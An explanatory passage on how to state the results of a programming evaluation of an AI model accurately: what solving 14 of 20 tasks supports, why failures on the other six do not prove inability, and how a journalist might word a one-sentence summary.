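Solving 14 of the 20 tasks supports the claim that the model can do those 14 under the stated conditions. The claim is useful to a customer who can provide the same conditions, check programs cheaply and pay up to $15 per run. A seller can't call the result a 70% success rate, because some of the tasks took many attempts. The claim leaves out the task solved only after fine-tuning, since customers receive the released model.

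**What was not shown.** "The model failed all 100 runs on each of the other six tasks, but this does not show that it is unable to do them. Our tests also do not show how well it does other kinds of work."

The failures justify saying that the model's success rate on each of the six tasks is probably below about 3% under the conditions the team tried, but they don't support the claim that the model can't program, or any claim about AI in general.

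A journalist with room for only one sentence should give the model's name and the percentage, and use the past tense: "[Model name] completed 15% of its test runs on 20 programming tasks." This leaves out a great deal, but readers won't mistake it for a claim about all AI.
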